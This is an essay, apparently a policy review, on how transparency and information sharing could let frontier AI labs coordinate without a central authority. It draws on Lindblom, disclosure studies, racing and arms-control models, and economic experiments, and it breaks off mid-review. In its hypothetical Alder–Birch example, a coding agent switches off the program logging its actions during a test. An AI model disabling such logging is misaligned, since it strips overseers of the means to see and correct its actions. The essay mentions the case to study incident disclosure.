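# Transparency and Information Sharing as Conditions for Coordinating AI Without a Central Authority

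## Coordination without a coordinator and the information it needs

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. Writers on AI policy call these companies frontier labs. Each lab decides for itself what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Governments monitor the labs, each under its own laws, but none has authority over all of them.

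AI labs' choices affect one another. A lab that spends three months on safety testing may lose customers to a rival that spends three weeks, and a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may defeat another's. A central authority, such as an international agency that licenses the training of large models, could coordinate them, but none exists. People who doubt that one will appear soon, or who distrust the idea, favor a looser arrangement in which each lab and government watches the others and adjusts its own conduct in response. They usually add that this requires transparency beyond what labs would offer if left alone, because nobody can respond to what they cannot see. Political scientists have studied such arrangements since the 1950s, mostly in budgets and markets, and their work makes the claim about transparency precise enough to test.

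### Mutual adjustment

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale University, arrived at the theory by studying government budgets. Economists at the time complained that the US Congress never considered the federal budget as a whole, since one set of committees authorised programmes, another voted the money, and nobody weighed total costs against total benefits. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, replied that nobody could do this, because the budget document ran to 2,000 pages, the committee hearings ran to many thousands more, and members of Congress disagreed about aims. Revenue and spending were still coordinated, though imperfectly.

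Lindblom took his explanation from an essay by Michael Polanyi, who had generalised from the way markets work. In this account, several decision-making centres face a problem that they all recognise and that no central body can solve. Each centre adjusts to the positions the others have taken, which gives the others reason to adjust in turn, until no centre needs to adjust again.

In one example, a president and some advisers propose a road-building programme for national defence, lighter traffic and economic development. They do not consider toll-road profits, each state's share of federal money or churchgoing. When the programme reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll roads bargain for changes. Churches get involved years later, when clergy notice that too many people are out driving on Sunday, and they may never connect the problem with the highways. Other parties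 thus take up the concerns that one neglects. The parties also do not have to agree on aims. For example, legislators can all vote for a sales tax for different reasons.

Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment, "partisan" because each party pursues its own ends, and wrote a book about it in 1965, *The Intelligence of Democracy*. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Lindblom*, the book's thesis is that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe their dealings with one another. This wording still allows for some rules.

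It is less clear whether Lindblom was describing this process or recommending it. Leslie Pal, a scholar of public policy, notes in *Assessing incrementalism* that Lindblom's writings, from the 1959 article "The Science of Muddling Through" to a reconsideration in 1979, contain no fully consistent version of the doctrine, and that the 1959 article seems to mix description with advice. The distinction matters for AI because labs plainly respond to one another's releases, but their responses may not produce a good result. The economists Klein and Orsborn draw a related distinction in *Coordination in the History of Economics*. In mutual coordination, each party's action is the best one for it given what the others do. In concatenate coordination, the whole pattern is a good one. Drivers who all keep left are mutually coordinated, even where everyone would be better off keeping right. Colluding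 firms are also mutually coordinated, though they leave the wider economy worse off. Rival labs could similarly settle into a pattern in which each hurries because the others do, with every lab responding sensibly to the rest.

### What walkers can see

In a 1983 talk, Lindblom gave a more everyday example, recorded in Kolderie's *Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (1983). People walking fast toward each other on a busy sidewalk sort themselves out and pass unhurt, with no coordinator telling them what to do. Lindblom said that under central control, information flows in to the centre and instructions flow back out, while under mutual adjustment, information flows among the independent parties. When someone in the audience asked whether mutual adjustment required a highly developed exchange of information, Lindblom agreed and called good information "essential" to people in such a system.

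On a sidewalk, the need for shared information is easy to miss because walkers provide it without trying. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2013), Alexandra Horowitz describes how people lean toward a destination once it is in sight and turn their heads up to seven steps before their bodies turn a corner, so an observer can predict their path almost to the step. She adds that their faces show whether they are reacting to something alarming behind an oncoming walker. In thick fog, the same polite people would collide because they couldn't see these signals.

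Outsiders cannot see an AI lab's unreleased models, test results or next training run unless somebody decides to disclose them.

Walkers also have a motive that labs may lack. Daniel Klein, writing for Econlib about roller skaters, observes that a collision is mutual, so each skater who looks after himself also looks after the other. In Kolderie's notes, Lindblom similarly relies on coordination being in each party's own interest. But a lab that skimps on safety testing may keep the whole gain while everybody shares the harm. Lindblom thought of distorted information as a problem of hierarchies, where subordinates have reasons to shade what they report upward, but competing labs may also gain by misleading one another.

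### What labs disclose, and to whom

Horowitz's walkers watch each other to learn where each person means to go and whether something has gone wrong nearby. The equivalents for labs can be called plan disclosure, which covers what a lab intends to release, train, slow down or pause, and incident disclosure, which covers particular events in which a model or safeguard failed. Two other kinds of disclosure have no obvious parallel on the street. Capability disclosure covers what a lab's models can do, including unreleased models, and safety-practice disclosure covers how the lab tests, secures and monitors its models.

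Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Another lab can change its own models the same week. A government can compel changes, but usually more slowly. The public, including customers, investors, employees and voters, can only apply pressure. The examples below show how disclosures of the same content can differ depending on the recipient.

| Content | To other labs | To governments | To the public |
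|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A warning that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in common software | Results of tests for help with biological weapons | Test scores published with a new model |
| Safety practices | How a lab isolates its agents during tests | Security measures too sensitive to publish | A published safety policy |
| Incidents | The exact method that defeated a safeguard | A formal report to a regulator | An account of what went wrong, of the kind labs issued in 2026 |
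| Plans | An offer to delay a release if others do | Notice of a large training run | Stated conditions for pausing |

### Three versions of the claim

People who call for transparency may mean that labs and governments cannot adjust to one another at all without disclosure. Cases of good adjustment without disclosure would count against this claim, and Lindblom's clergy seem to be one. Nobody told them about the highway programme, but they noticed who was missing on Sunday, which was enough to act on. A lab can similarly learn much about its rivals by using their released products or hiring their former staff. Convention also reduces how much people need to know. In the example in Wikisum, walkers pass on the right though nobody tells them to, and two people who both keep right need to watch each other less. The claim that disclosure is necessary is therefore most plausible for what outsiders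 cannot observe, such as an unreleased model or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), and for dangers that, unlike the churches' problem, could not wait years for a correction.

A more modest version of the claim is that disclosure helps parties adjust sooner, more often, or with better results. Testing it requires comparing similar parties with and without the information, or the same parties before and after they receive it. A finding of no difference would count against the claim. Evidence that disclosure does harm would count against it more strongly, for instance if labs that learn of a rival's lead cut their testing to catch up, or if labs use what they learn to collude.

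The strongest version of the claim is that disclosure is sufficient for people to adjust. A single case in which recipients had good information and did nothing would refute this as a general rule, and American hospitals come close to being one. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. States set up systems to disclose errors, but *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that these had not worked. Part of the problem was bad information, since errors are hard to define and easy to hide, and that part is little evidence about whether good information is sufficient. But surveys also suggested that most patients ignored hospital report cards even where they had them, and kept choosing on the advice of their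 doctors, friends and families.

### The action cycle

Archon Fung, David Weil, Mary Graham and Elena Fagotto examined eight American disclosure systems, including nutrition labels, to find out why some worked and others did not. They concluded that a disclosure works only if it passes through six steps, which they call the action cycle. To see how these steps would apply to AI, suppose that a lab named Alder finds a fault in its coding agent, and that its rival Birch is about to release a similar agent.

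1. *The transparency system.* Under an agreement between the two labs, each tells the other within ten days when a model defeats a safeguard.
2. *New information.* Alder tells Birch that its agent, in an internal test, switched off the program that logged its actions. It sends the test along with the message.
3. *The user's perception and calculation.* Birch's safety staff see that their own agent has a similar design and that its release is three weeks away.
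4. *The user's action.* They run the test, get the same result, postpone the release by a month and move the logging to a computer that the agent cannot reach.
5. *The discloser's perception and calculation.* Alder's managers learn of the delay and the reason for it. They conclude that a proper repair will not cost them customers.
6. *The discloser's response.* Alder copies Birch's logging arrangement and holds its own agent back until it passes.

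The chain can break at several points. Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it has value for their goals, fits the routines by which they already decide, and makes sense to them. Alder's message has no value to Birch if Birch sells no agents. It doesn't fit Birch's routines if it arrives the day after the release or goes to lawyers who file it, and it doesn't make sense to Birch if it mentions only "an anomaly" and leaves out the test. The same conditions apply when Alder interprets Birch's reaction. If Birch repairs its agent and keeps quiet, one agent becomes safer but Alder has nothing to respond to. Fung and colleagues say that information must become embedded in both sides' decisions, and they call its embedding in users' decisions "necessary but not sufficient".

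Birch might also take the message as a sign that Alder is in trouble and bring its own release forward. Alder's disclosure would then change Birch's behavior without achieving its aim. Fung and colleagues illustrate this difference between having effects and being effective with a shopper who reads the label, picks the biscuits with the fewest calories and ends up eating more saturated fat. Similarly, actions can fit together without forming a good overall pattern.

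Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County is the standard example of disclosure that changes customers' choices and, in response, businesses' behavior. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to post an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it when choosing where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. Success on this scale is not the norm. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) widened the study to eighteen policies, some of them international, and judged that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

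Fung and colleagues define a transparency system as a government mandate to inform the public. Their definition therefore excludes private exchange between AI labs, although they count competitors and regulators among possible users. In mutual adjustment, each lab both discloses and uses information, so two cycles have to run together. Studies that look only for changes after a disclosure would also miss some effects, because disclosers often act before any user does. For example, manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases were published.

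### Sharing, reporting and response

The channel partly determines which step of the cycle a disclosure reaches. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. The Forum is the industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information. The paper describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among labs, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, usually starts before anything has gone wrong, and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The law usually requires it, as it now does in California, New York and Illinois. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering,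 led in real time mostly by the affected lab's own staff.

Of Lindblom's two models, sharing fits mutual adjustment, because information passes between independent parties. Reporting resembles central control, because information flows to a central authority. If the authority doesn't pass a report on, the other labs learn nothing from it, and only the authority can adjust.

The Forum would leave near misses and other minor warning signs mainly to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad reporting duties make serious cases harder to spot and discourage firms from speaking early. It adds that firms will share less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the companies that would have to report, and under a voluntary scheme they would also choose which near misses to disclose. Their own agreement, signed in March 2025, covers vulnerabilities,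 threats and dangerous capabilities. It does not cover plans, though people walking near each other look first for where others intend to go.

The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not make the recipient able to act on the report, which is true whoever says it. A regulator whose staff cannot rerun a lab's test may receive a complete report on time and still get no further than the third step of the cycle.

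## Formal models of rivals who can see each other

Game theorists study mutual adjustment with mathematical models. They specify what each party wants, can do and knows, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Theorists can isolate the effect of disclosure by varying only what the parties know, which is very hard to do in a real industry. The results hold only under the models' assumptions. Depending on those assumptions, letting rivals see each other can prevent a disaster or make one more likely.

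### A race in which everyone can see the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a ceiling, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

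A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the level of enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two labs know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then win the race and could expect a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value the laggard puts on that. Staying behind is at least as good when

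*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it, so its safety is its lead divided by the enmity, *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6. Two labs that are exactly level take no precautions at all, however mild their enmity.

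Now suppose that each lab knows only its own capability, that capabilities range up to 2 and that enmity is 1. In equilibrium, each lab sets its safety at half its capability, so a leader with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. If capabilities were disclosed, the leader would raise its safety to 1 against a rival with a capability of 0.4, but lower it to 0.1 against a rival with a capability of 1.5. Disclosing capabilities can therefore slow a race or speed it up, depending on how close the rivals are.

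Armstrong and colleagues also considered a case in which teams do not know even their own capabilities. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| Enmity (*e*) | Ceiling on capability (*µ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
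| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The paper mainly concludes that more information increases danger. Much of that increase comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which disclosure between labs does not affect, since a lab already has its own test results. The last two columns show the effect of disclosure, which varies. When the ceiling is high, a team can gain little by skimping on safety, and secrecy is safer. Publicity is safer when the ceiling and the enmity are both low, as in the bottom row.

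When the ceiling on capability, *µ*, is high, secrecy is relatively safe because a lab that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak lab wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous if the top two labs are close in capability, which becomes more likely as labs are added. With *n* labs, the average gap between the top two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks from a third of the ceiling with two labs to a sixth with five.

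Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share knowledge in some situations and to keep it secret in others. They added in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. The teams in their model cannot make agreements, so the model leaves out this drawback of secrecy.

### When a lead does not settle the race

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that state 1 wins is

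exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.3, it wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86% at 6 and 95% at 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, and the authors recover the rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

When the model includes luck, two equally capable rivals who can see each other no longer abandon all their precautions, because a slightly higher score only slightly improves the odds of winning. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities were safer than private ones when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above it.

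It therefore matters which side of that line AI is on, but nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where researchers do not know what will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed, the US government spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Frontier labs that mostly scale up and refine a known kind of model look more like the later stage, which would make it riskier for them to reveal that they are closely matched.

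Hiding capabilities can also be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it still produced more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this buildup. They contrast this case with the launch of the Sputnik satellite the same year, which publicly demonstrated Soviet capabilities to a rival that was close behind and set off the space race.

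They offer one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases are illustrations more than tests. Their example of a close race under secrecy is South Africa's nuclear programme, which fits awkwardly because South Africa was not racing anyone of similar strength.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race whose loser can cause accidents, as a lab that finishes second can while testing its models. Safety falls regardless of what the parties know, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. One remedy they mention is for leaders to share technology with weak laggards in return for their staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The shared know-how compensates the laggard, which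 can value it even if it learns nothing about the leader's plans.

Models differ on whether labs would slow down if they learned more about the danger itself. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, safety rises or stays the same when a disaster becomes more harmful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the parties choose when to deploy, the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. They race as if there were no risk, however large it is, because waiting means coming second. If that describes AI labs, even a frightening incident report would not be enough to make any one of them stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue more hopefully that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

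### Proof of compliance that gives too much away

Parties to a moratorium want to know whether the others are keeping it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states seldom make arms control agreements even though arming is expensive for everyone. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could always let inspectors in, so what needs explaining is why it refuses.

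In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A watches state B, which can keep a deal or arm in secret. Suppose a round of secret arming costs B 1 unit and has a one-in-five chance of success, which is worth 50. B forfeits a reward of 15 if A catches it or if it succeeds, since success reveals the cheating. Ignoring discounting of future payoffs, B expects to gain 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9 from cheating. If A detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*, B expects to lose 15 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*). The loss equals the gain when *τ* is 0.5, so A has to catch at least half of B's failed attempts for the deal to hold. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

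The level of monitoring has a maximum too, the security requirement. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn where a base is weak, and beyond some level of openness, A would do better to attack with that knowledge than to keep the deal. If the maximum in the example is 0.7, any level of monitoring between 0.5 and 0.7 makes a deal possible. If it is 0.4, no deal is possible, although both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this limit, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

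They find the trade-off in three settings:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites at issue were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the weapons work and guarded him. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.
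- **The 1920s and 1930s.** Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open yards, so the great powers limited them by treaty without inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors. Britain refused, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".
- **The Cold War.** Satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos. Mobile missiles required inspections, and the United States at first proposed that inspectors go anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept this itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed no technical details of the others.

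Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, which mostly show what leaders worried about, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off exists than that it explains most failures. In a later book, Vaynman adds that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make agreement easier, and that states that had expected deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

An AI lab that promised to pause training would face a similar problem. Records of its chips' activity might prove that it had stopped, but they might also show rivals how it trains its models. A rival lab would use this information to compete, not to attack as a hostile state might, so the harm would be smaller, but a lab could still find it too great. The factory sensor suggests building a check that establishes one fact and reveals little else. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that reports only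 whether each side is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party to report cheating and keep their secrets, and the CIA's work in Iraq gives a suspicious government reason to doubt that it would.

### Why a private warning may fail

Labs that want to pause together and have nothing to hide may still fail to do so if they rely on private messages. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two parties who should act together only in certain circumstances, when only one of them learns whether those circumstances hold.

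Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs of the action cycle, are about to train similar models. Alder runs a test that will show whether the training is dangerous. Before the test, both labs believe there is a one in four chance that it is. If the training is dangerous, a joint pause is worth 10 to each lab and continuing is worth 0. If it is safe, both do best to continue. A lab that pauses alone loses 20 whether or not the training is dangerous.

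If the test shows danger, Alder's computer sends Birch a message. Birch's computer automatically confirms it, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each lab can see how many messages it has received.

If Birch hears nothing, it can be almost certain that the training is safe, so it continues. If Alder finds danger but receives no confirmation, either its message or Birch's reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, at 50.25%, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. Birch will continue if the message was lost, so pausing would bring Alder at best 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, an expected loss of about 5, and Alder therefore continues too.

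If Birch has received one message but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same odds about Alder and also continues training. The same reasoning applies after every later message. Both labs still train after a hundred confirmations, when each knows that the training is dangerous and that the other knows it too.

The labs lack common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A public announcement creates it at once. If Alder reports the result at a meeting that both labs attend, neither has to wonder whether the other heard, and pausing together becomes an equilibrium. The announcement doesn't guarantee a joint pause, because continuing together is still an equilibrium too: a lab that expects its rival to continue loses by pausing alone.

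Much of the coordination failure comes from the confirmations. If the labs agree beforehand that a single message counts and that nobody will reply, Birch pauses when the message arrives. Alder is 99% sure that it arrived, so its expected payoff from pausing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. A private channel can thus work between two labs if they agree in advance what a message commits them to. Coordination is harder with more labs. In *Faulty Communication*, which builds on Rubinstein's game, coordination can still fail when several players meet publicly in smaller groups but never all at once. Labs that warn one another two or three at a time could be in that position.

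Real managers are unlikely to reason through a hundred steps, and experiments would have to test whether people behave as such models predict. But the result depends less on long chains of reasoning than it may seem. Birch and Alder hesitate from the first missing reply because each would lose more by pausing alone than it would gain if both paused.

### Adding more parties

Most of these examples have two parties. In *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, Scharpf and Mohr (1994) simulated several of Lindblom's forms of mutual adjustment on a computer to see what happens as the number of parties grows. Each party has a few options, and the program assigns it a random payoff between 0 and 100 for every combination of everyone's choices. The parties move one at a time, without looking ahead. Scharpf and Mohr scored the total payoff from 0 for the worst possible combination to 1 for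 the best.

Under the simplest rule, which Lindblom called parametric adjustment, each party responds to what the others have already done and ignores how its own choice affects them. With two options each, two parties reached an equilibrium in 90 of 100 runs, six parties in 30 and twelve parties in only 6. In the other runs, they kept cycling through the same choices. Even when the parties reached an equilibrium, the result was sometimes worse. In five of 28 such runs with three parties and three options each, the total payoff was lower at the end than at the start.

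Another rule gives every party a veto over moves that would leave it worse off. This prevents losses but blocks most improvements once there are many parties. Starting from the worst position, four parties gained 0.51 on average and twelve gained 0.02. When a party could compensate the losers so that they would not veto a move, the gains were 0.68 for four and still only 0.03 for twelve.

The approach that worked best was a mixture in which two or three parties form a coalition, pool their options and choose what is best for them jointly, but must get outsiders' consent or compensate them. With eight parties, such small coalitions reached between two-thirds and three-quarters of the best possible total. A coalition of everyone would reach all of it but would require much more negotiation. If each member has three options, three members have to compare 27 combinations and agree on how to divide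 the gains between 3 pairs. Eight members have 6,561 combinations and 28 pairs, and twelve have 531,441 combinations and 66 pairs.

For AI, this seems to favor a core group of two or three labs that coordinate closely and bargain with the rest. But the good results depended on a rule that nobody may harm another party's position without its consent. Frontier labs have no such rule, and each decides alone when to release a model. When Scharpf and Mohr let outsiders respond freely to a small coalition, much of the gain disappeared.

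The mixture also relies on information that labs may be reluctant to give. Parametric adjustment requires only that parties can see moves already made, but bargaining requires them to reveal what they stand to gain or lose. Scharpf and Mohr assumed that parties do this truthfully and costlessly, though they admit that real negotiators have reasons to distort the truth. The random payoffs also don't represent any particular kind of conflict. Scharpf and Mohr warn that mutual adjustment can leave everybody worse off than before in a situation like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party gains by defecting whatever the others do. They add that it can break down between parties that care mainly about beating each other, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues mean by enmity.

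### What the models assume about disclosure

| Model | What the parties can see | Agreements | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities, in the public case | None | Capabilities, to rivals |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities, in the public case, with luck deciding part of the race | None | Capabilities, to rivals |
| Coe and Vaynman | Signs of cheating, more or less reliably | Possible if monitoring is good enough and safe enough | Plans and whether a party is keeping to them, to a rival or third party |
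| Rubinstein | Messages that may get lost | None binding, though both may want to act together | News of a danger, to one rival |
| Scharpf and Mohr | Past moves and, when bargaining, each other's gains and losses | Possible, at a cost that rises with numbers | Plans and interests, to everyone affected |

Whether secrecy or openness is better in these models depends largely on whether the parties can cooperate. In the racing models, nobody can promise to slow down, so a lab that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its precautions. If the same two labs could make a deal and verify it, learning that they were level might persuade both that neither could win safely, and give them a reason to negotiate. This suggests that labs would do better to set up a way of verifying a pause before they disclose a narrow lead, though none of the five models tests that order of events.

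In the racing models, the parties never see each other's precautions. Each knows its rival's capability but has to work out how much safety the rival will choose. A lab that wrongly believes its rival is skimping on safety may skimp too. Disclosing safety practices could correct this mistake, but it might also show a less scrupulous rival how far it has to cut precautions to get ahead. Governments appear only as racers or parties to a deal, never as regulators with power over the labs, and the public does not appear.

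## Laboratory experiments on information and cooperation

Researchers can test models like these by paying people to play the games, usually on computers and with anonymous partners. As in the models, they can vary what the players know about one another and keep everything else the same. The players are rivals or partners, and no regulator or public is watching, so the results mainly concern what AI labs disclose to each other.

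### Copying the most successful rival

Economists have long suspected that openness helps firms collude. In 1964, George Stigler argued that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to a cartel. If firms can see one another's conduct, they can detect and punish cheating. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, 2000) tested the broader idea that firms compete less when they know more about their rivals.

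Ninety-six people at Humboldt University in Berlin played in groups of four, with each player running a firm for 40 rounds. In half the groups, players chose how much to produce, and higher output by any firm lowered everyone's price. An on-screen calculator showed each player the most profitable response to whatever the others might do. After each round, six of these groups learned only the average output of the other firms. The other six also learned what each firm had produced and earned.

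Over the last 20 rounds, firms that saw only averages produced 74.7 units each, almost exactly the Nash equilibrium of 74.5. Firms that saw individual results produced 83.4 units each, and their average price was 52, compared with 76 for the other firms. Every group that saw individual results produced more than any group that saw only averages. No group came close to colluding, which would have meant producing 49.7 units each.

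Huck and colleagues explain this by imitation. Suppose all four firms produce 74.5 units and earn 5,550 points a round, and one of them then raises its output to 90. Under the experiment's formulas, its profit falls to 5,310 because it has pushed down its own price, but the other three now earn only 4,780, so the firm that made the mistake is the most profitable. If the others copy it, each firm earns 2,520. Half of the informed players' choices were within 10% of the output of the previous round's most profitable firm. Just under a third were within 10% of the output that would have earned the most against the rivals' previous outputs.

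In the remaining groups, players set prices, and the extra information made no significant difference. Huck and colleagues suggest that copying the leader in these groups usually means cutting one's price, which plainly loses money on each sale, while the cost of producing more is easier to overlook. Shortening safety testing seems more like producing more, since a lab gains the saved weeks at once and may never see the added risk.

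More competition hurts the four firms but helps their customers, and Huck and colleagues tentatively interpret their results as a reason to publish firms' data. When Danish regulators published such data for concrete, prices rose instead of falling. If AI labs compete by taking fewer precautions, however, competition may hurt outsiders as well as the labs.

In a companion experiment, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) found that more information about demand and costs made players compete less, while more information about rivals' output and profits made them compete more.

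### Contributions or earnings

The same information can have different effects depending on its format. In a public good game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Each player earns the most by giving nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. Earlier studies had shown that players can sustain cooperation if they can punish one another. In *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, Nikiforakis (2010) showed some players what each group member had contributed and others what each member had earned. Those who saw earnings cooperated significantly less, and their groups earned less.

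An example with invented numbers shows why this is surprising. Four players have 20 coins each, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Earnings before any punishment | 24 | 24 | 29 | 39 |

Anyone who knows the rules can work out either row from the other, so the format does not change incentives. But the first row makes Dan look like the member who let the group down, while the second makes him look like the winner. Nikiforakis's data suggest that the format works as a coordination device by influencing how much each group expects its members to give.

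The AI equivalents might be a ranking of labs by test scores or revenue and a ranking by time spent on safety testing. The analogy probably understates the difference, because nobody can calculate a lab's precautions from its revenue.

### How clearly partners see each other

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied the precision of the information but not its subject. They recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. If both partners cooperated, each earned 25 points a round, and if neither did, each earned 16. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator 15. Each game had a one in ten chance of ending after every round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

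In most versions, players could not see what their partner had done. Both saw the same number, which was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, plus a random error that averaged zero. When the errors were large, a cooperating pair would often see a number that suggested cheating. The last two columns below show how much of the gain from full cooperation pairs could achieve in theory, and how much they achieved after some practice.

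| Signal | Chance that two cooperators see a number below 18 | Highest gain in theory | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Small error | 7% | 95% | 77% |
| Medium error | 30% | 49% | 70% |
| Large error | 41% | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | – | 0% | 27% |

The gain fell at every step. Cooperation did not collapse where it should have in theory, but students who met a new partner every round achieved 42%, so a very noisy signal was hardly better than having no lasting relationship. The groups were almost alike at the start but differed by their third game.

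Most players were conditional cooperators, who cooperated as long as their partner seemed to. When players could see exactly what had happened, they cooperated 94% of the time after a round in which both had cooperated, but only 43% of the time after a round in which they had cooperated and their partner had defected. With a noisy signal, most cooperated if the latest number was above some cut-off. Under this rule, a number that is low by chance can set off retaliation when nobody has defected.

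People can partly correct for noisy signals. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) found that pairs sustained cooperation even when each partner saw a different noisy signal, and that players were more lenient when signals were noisy than when they were exact. A lab's statement that it "tests its models extensively" is also a noisy signal, since a lab that had just halved its testing could publish the same sentence. Labs could similarly be lenient by agreeing in advance not to treat one ambiguous report as a breach.

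### Talk and fines

In those games, players could respond to one another only through their choices. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let players talk, fine one another, or do both. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reviews this research.

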